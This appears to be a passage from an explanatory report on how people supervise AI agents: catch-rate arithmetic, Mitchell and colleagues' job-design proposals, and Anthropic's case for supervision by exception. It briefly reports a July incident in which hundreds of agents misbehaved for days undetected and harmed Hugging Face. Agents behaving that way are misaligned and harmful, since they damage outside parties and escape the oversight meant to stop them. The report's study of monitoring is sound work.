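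Suppose an agent fails at 20% of its tasks and its supervisor catches 80% of the failures, so 4% of tasks end badly. A new version fails at only 10%, but the supervisor thinks it almost never fails and catches just 40% of the failures. The share of tasks that end badly rises to 6%. The remedy in this case is to tell the supervisor how often the agent fails, which costs less than retraining.

For fatigue and fading skills, Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the job itself:

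- supervisors regularly do the underlying work without an agent;
- they rotate between tasks, take enforced breaks, and share long-running jobs in shifts;
- the person who approves an agent's work is not someone who gains from its approval;
- employers plant known errors, and a supervisor who misses them gets a break or more training.

Most of these ideas come from research on other kinds of work, and the paper reports no trial showing how much they improve the supervision of agents. They also have drawbacks. Having staff do some work unaided takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Tracking how quickly staff approve requests is a form of workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and employees may learn to look attentive without paying attention.

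### The case for supervision by exception

The opposing view is that people should let agents work and step in only when something needs their attention. Anthropic advises governments not to require human approval of every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It thinks the focus should be on whether people can notice problems and intervene.

The low catch rates for dangerous commands support the first half of this advice. Alibaba's experiment partly supports the second half, because workers who took over after technical failures achieved the same quality as people who had handled the whole chat. Anthropic reports that business customers who use automatic review produce about 25% more proposed code changes. Those customers chose to use it, so they may have been more productive already, and producing more code is not evidence of good supervision.

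July's attack on Hugging Face is the strongest evidence against relying only on exceptions to trigger human review. Hundreds of agents misbehaved for days, and no alert led OpenAI to stop them before they had harmed another company. Approving every step would have been unrealistic with 1,200 agents, but working barriers between them and a monitor on their communications might have been a realistic alternative.

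The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to work freely within set bounds and think that constant approval requests wear people out. But they object to the assumption that people who rarely intervene will remain able to do so. One reply is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents act, while search engines only return results for the user to judge. They add that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust.

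How well people can supervise a long-running agent probably depends on the kind of work. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Mistakes can also be harder to reverse. A developer who finds a mistake in the morning can restore the previous day's version, but a lawyer who finds that an agent has sent a client's confidential documents to the other side is too late to prevent the disclosure.
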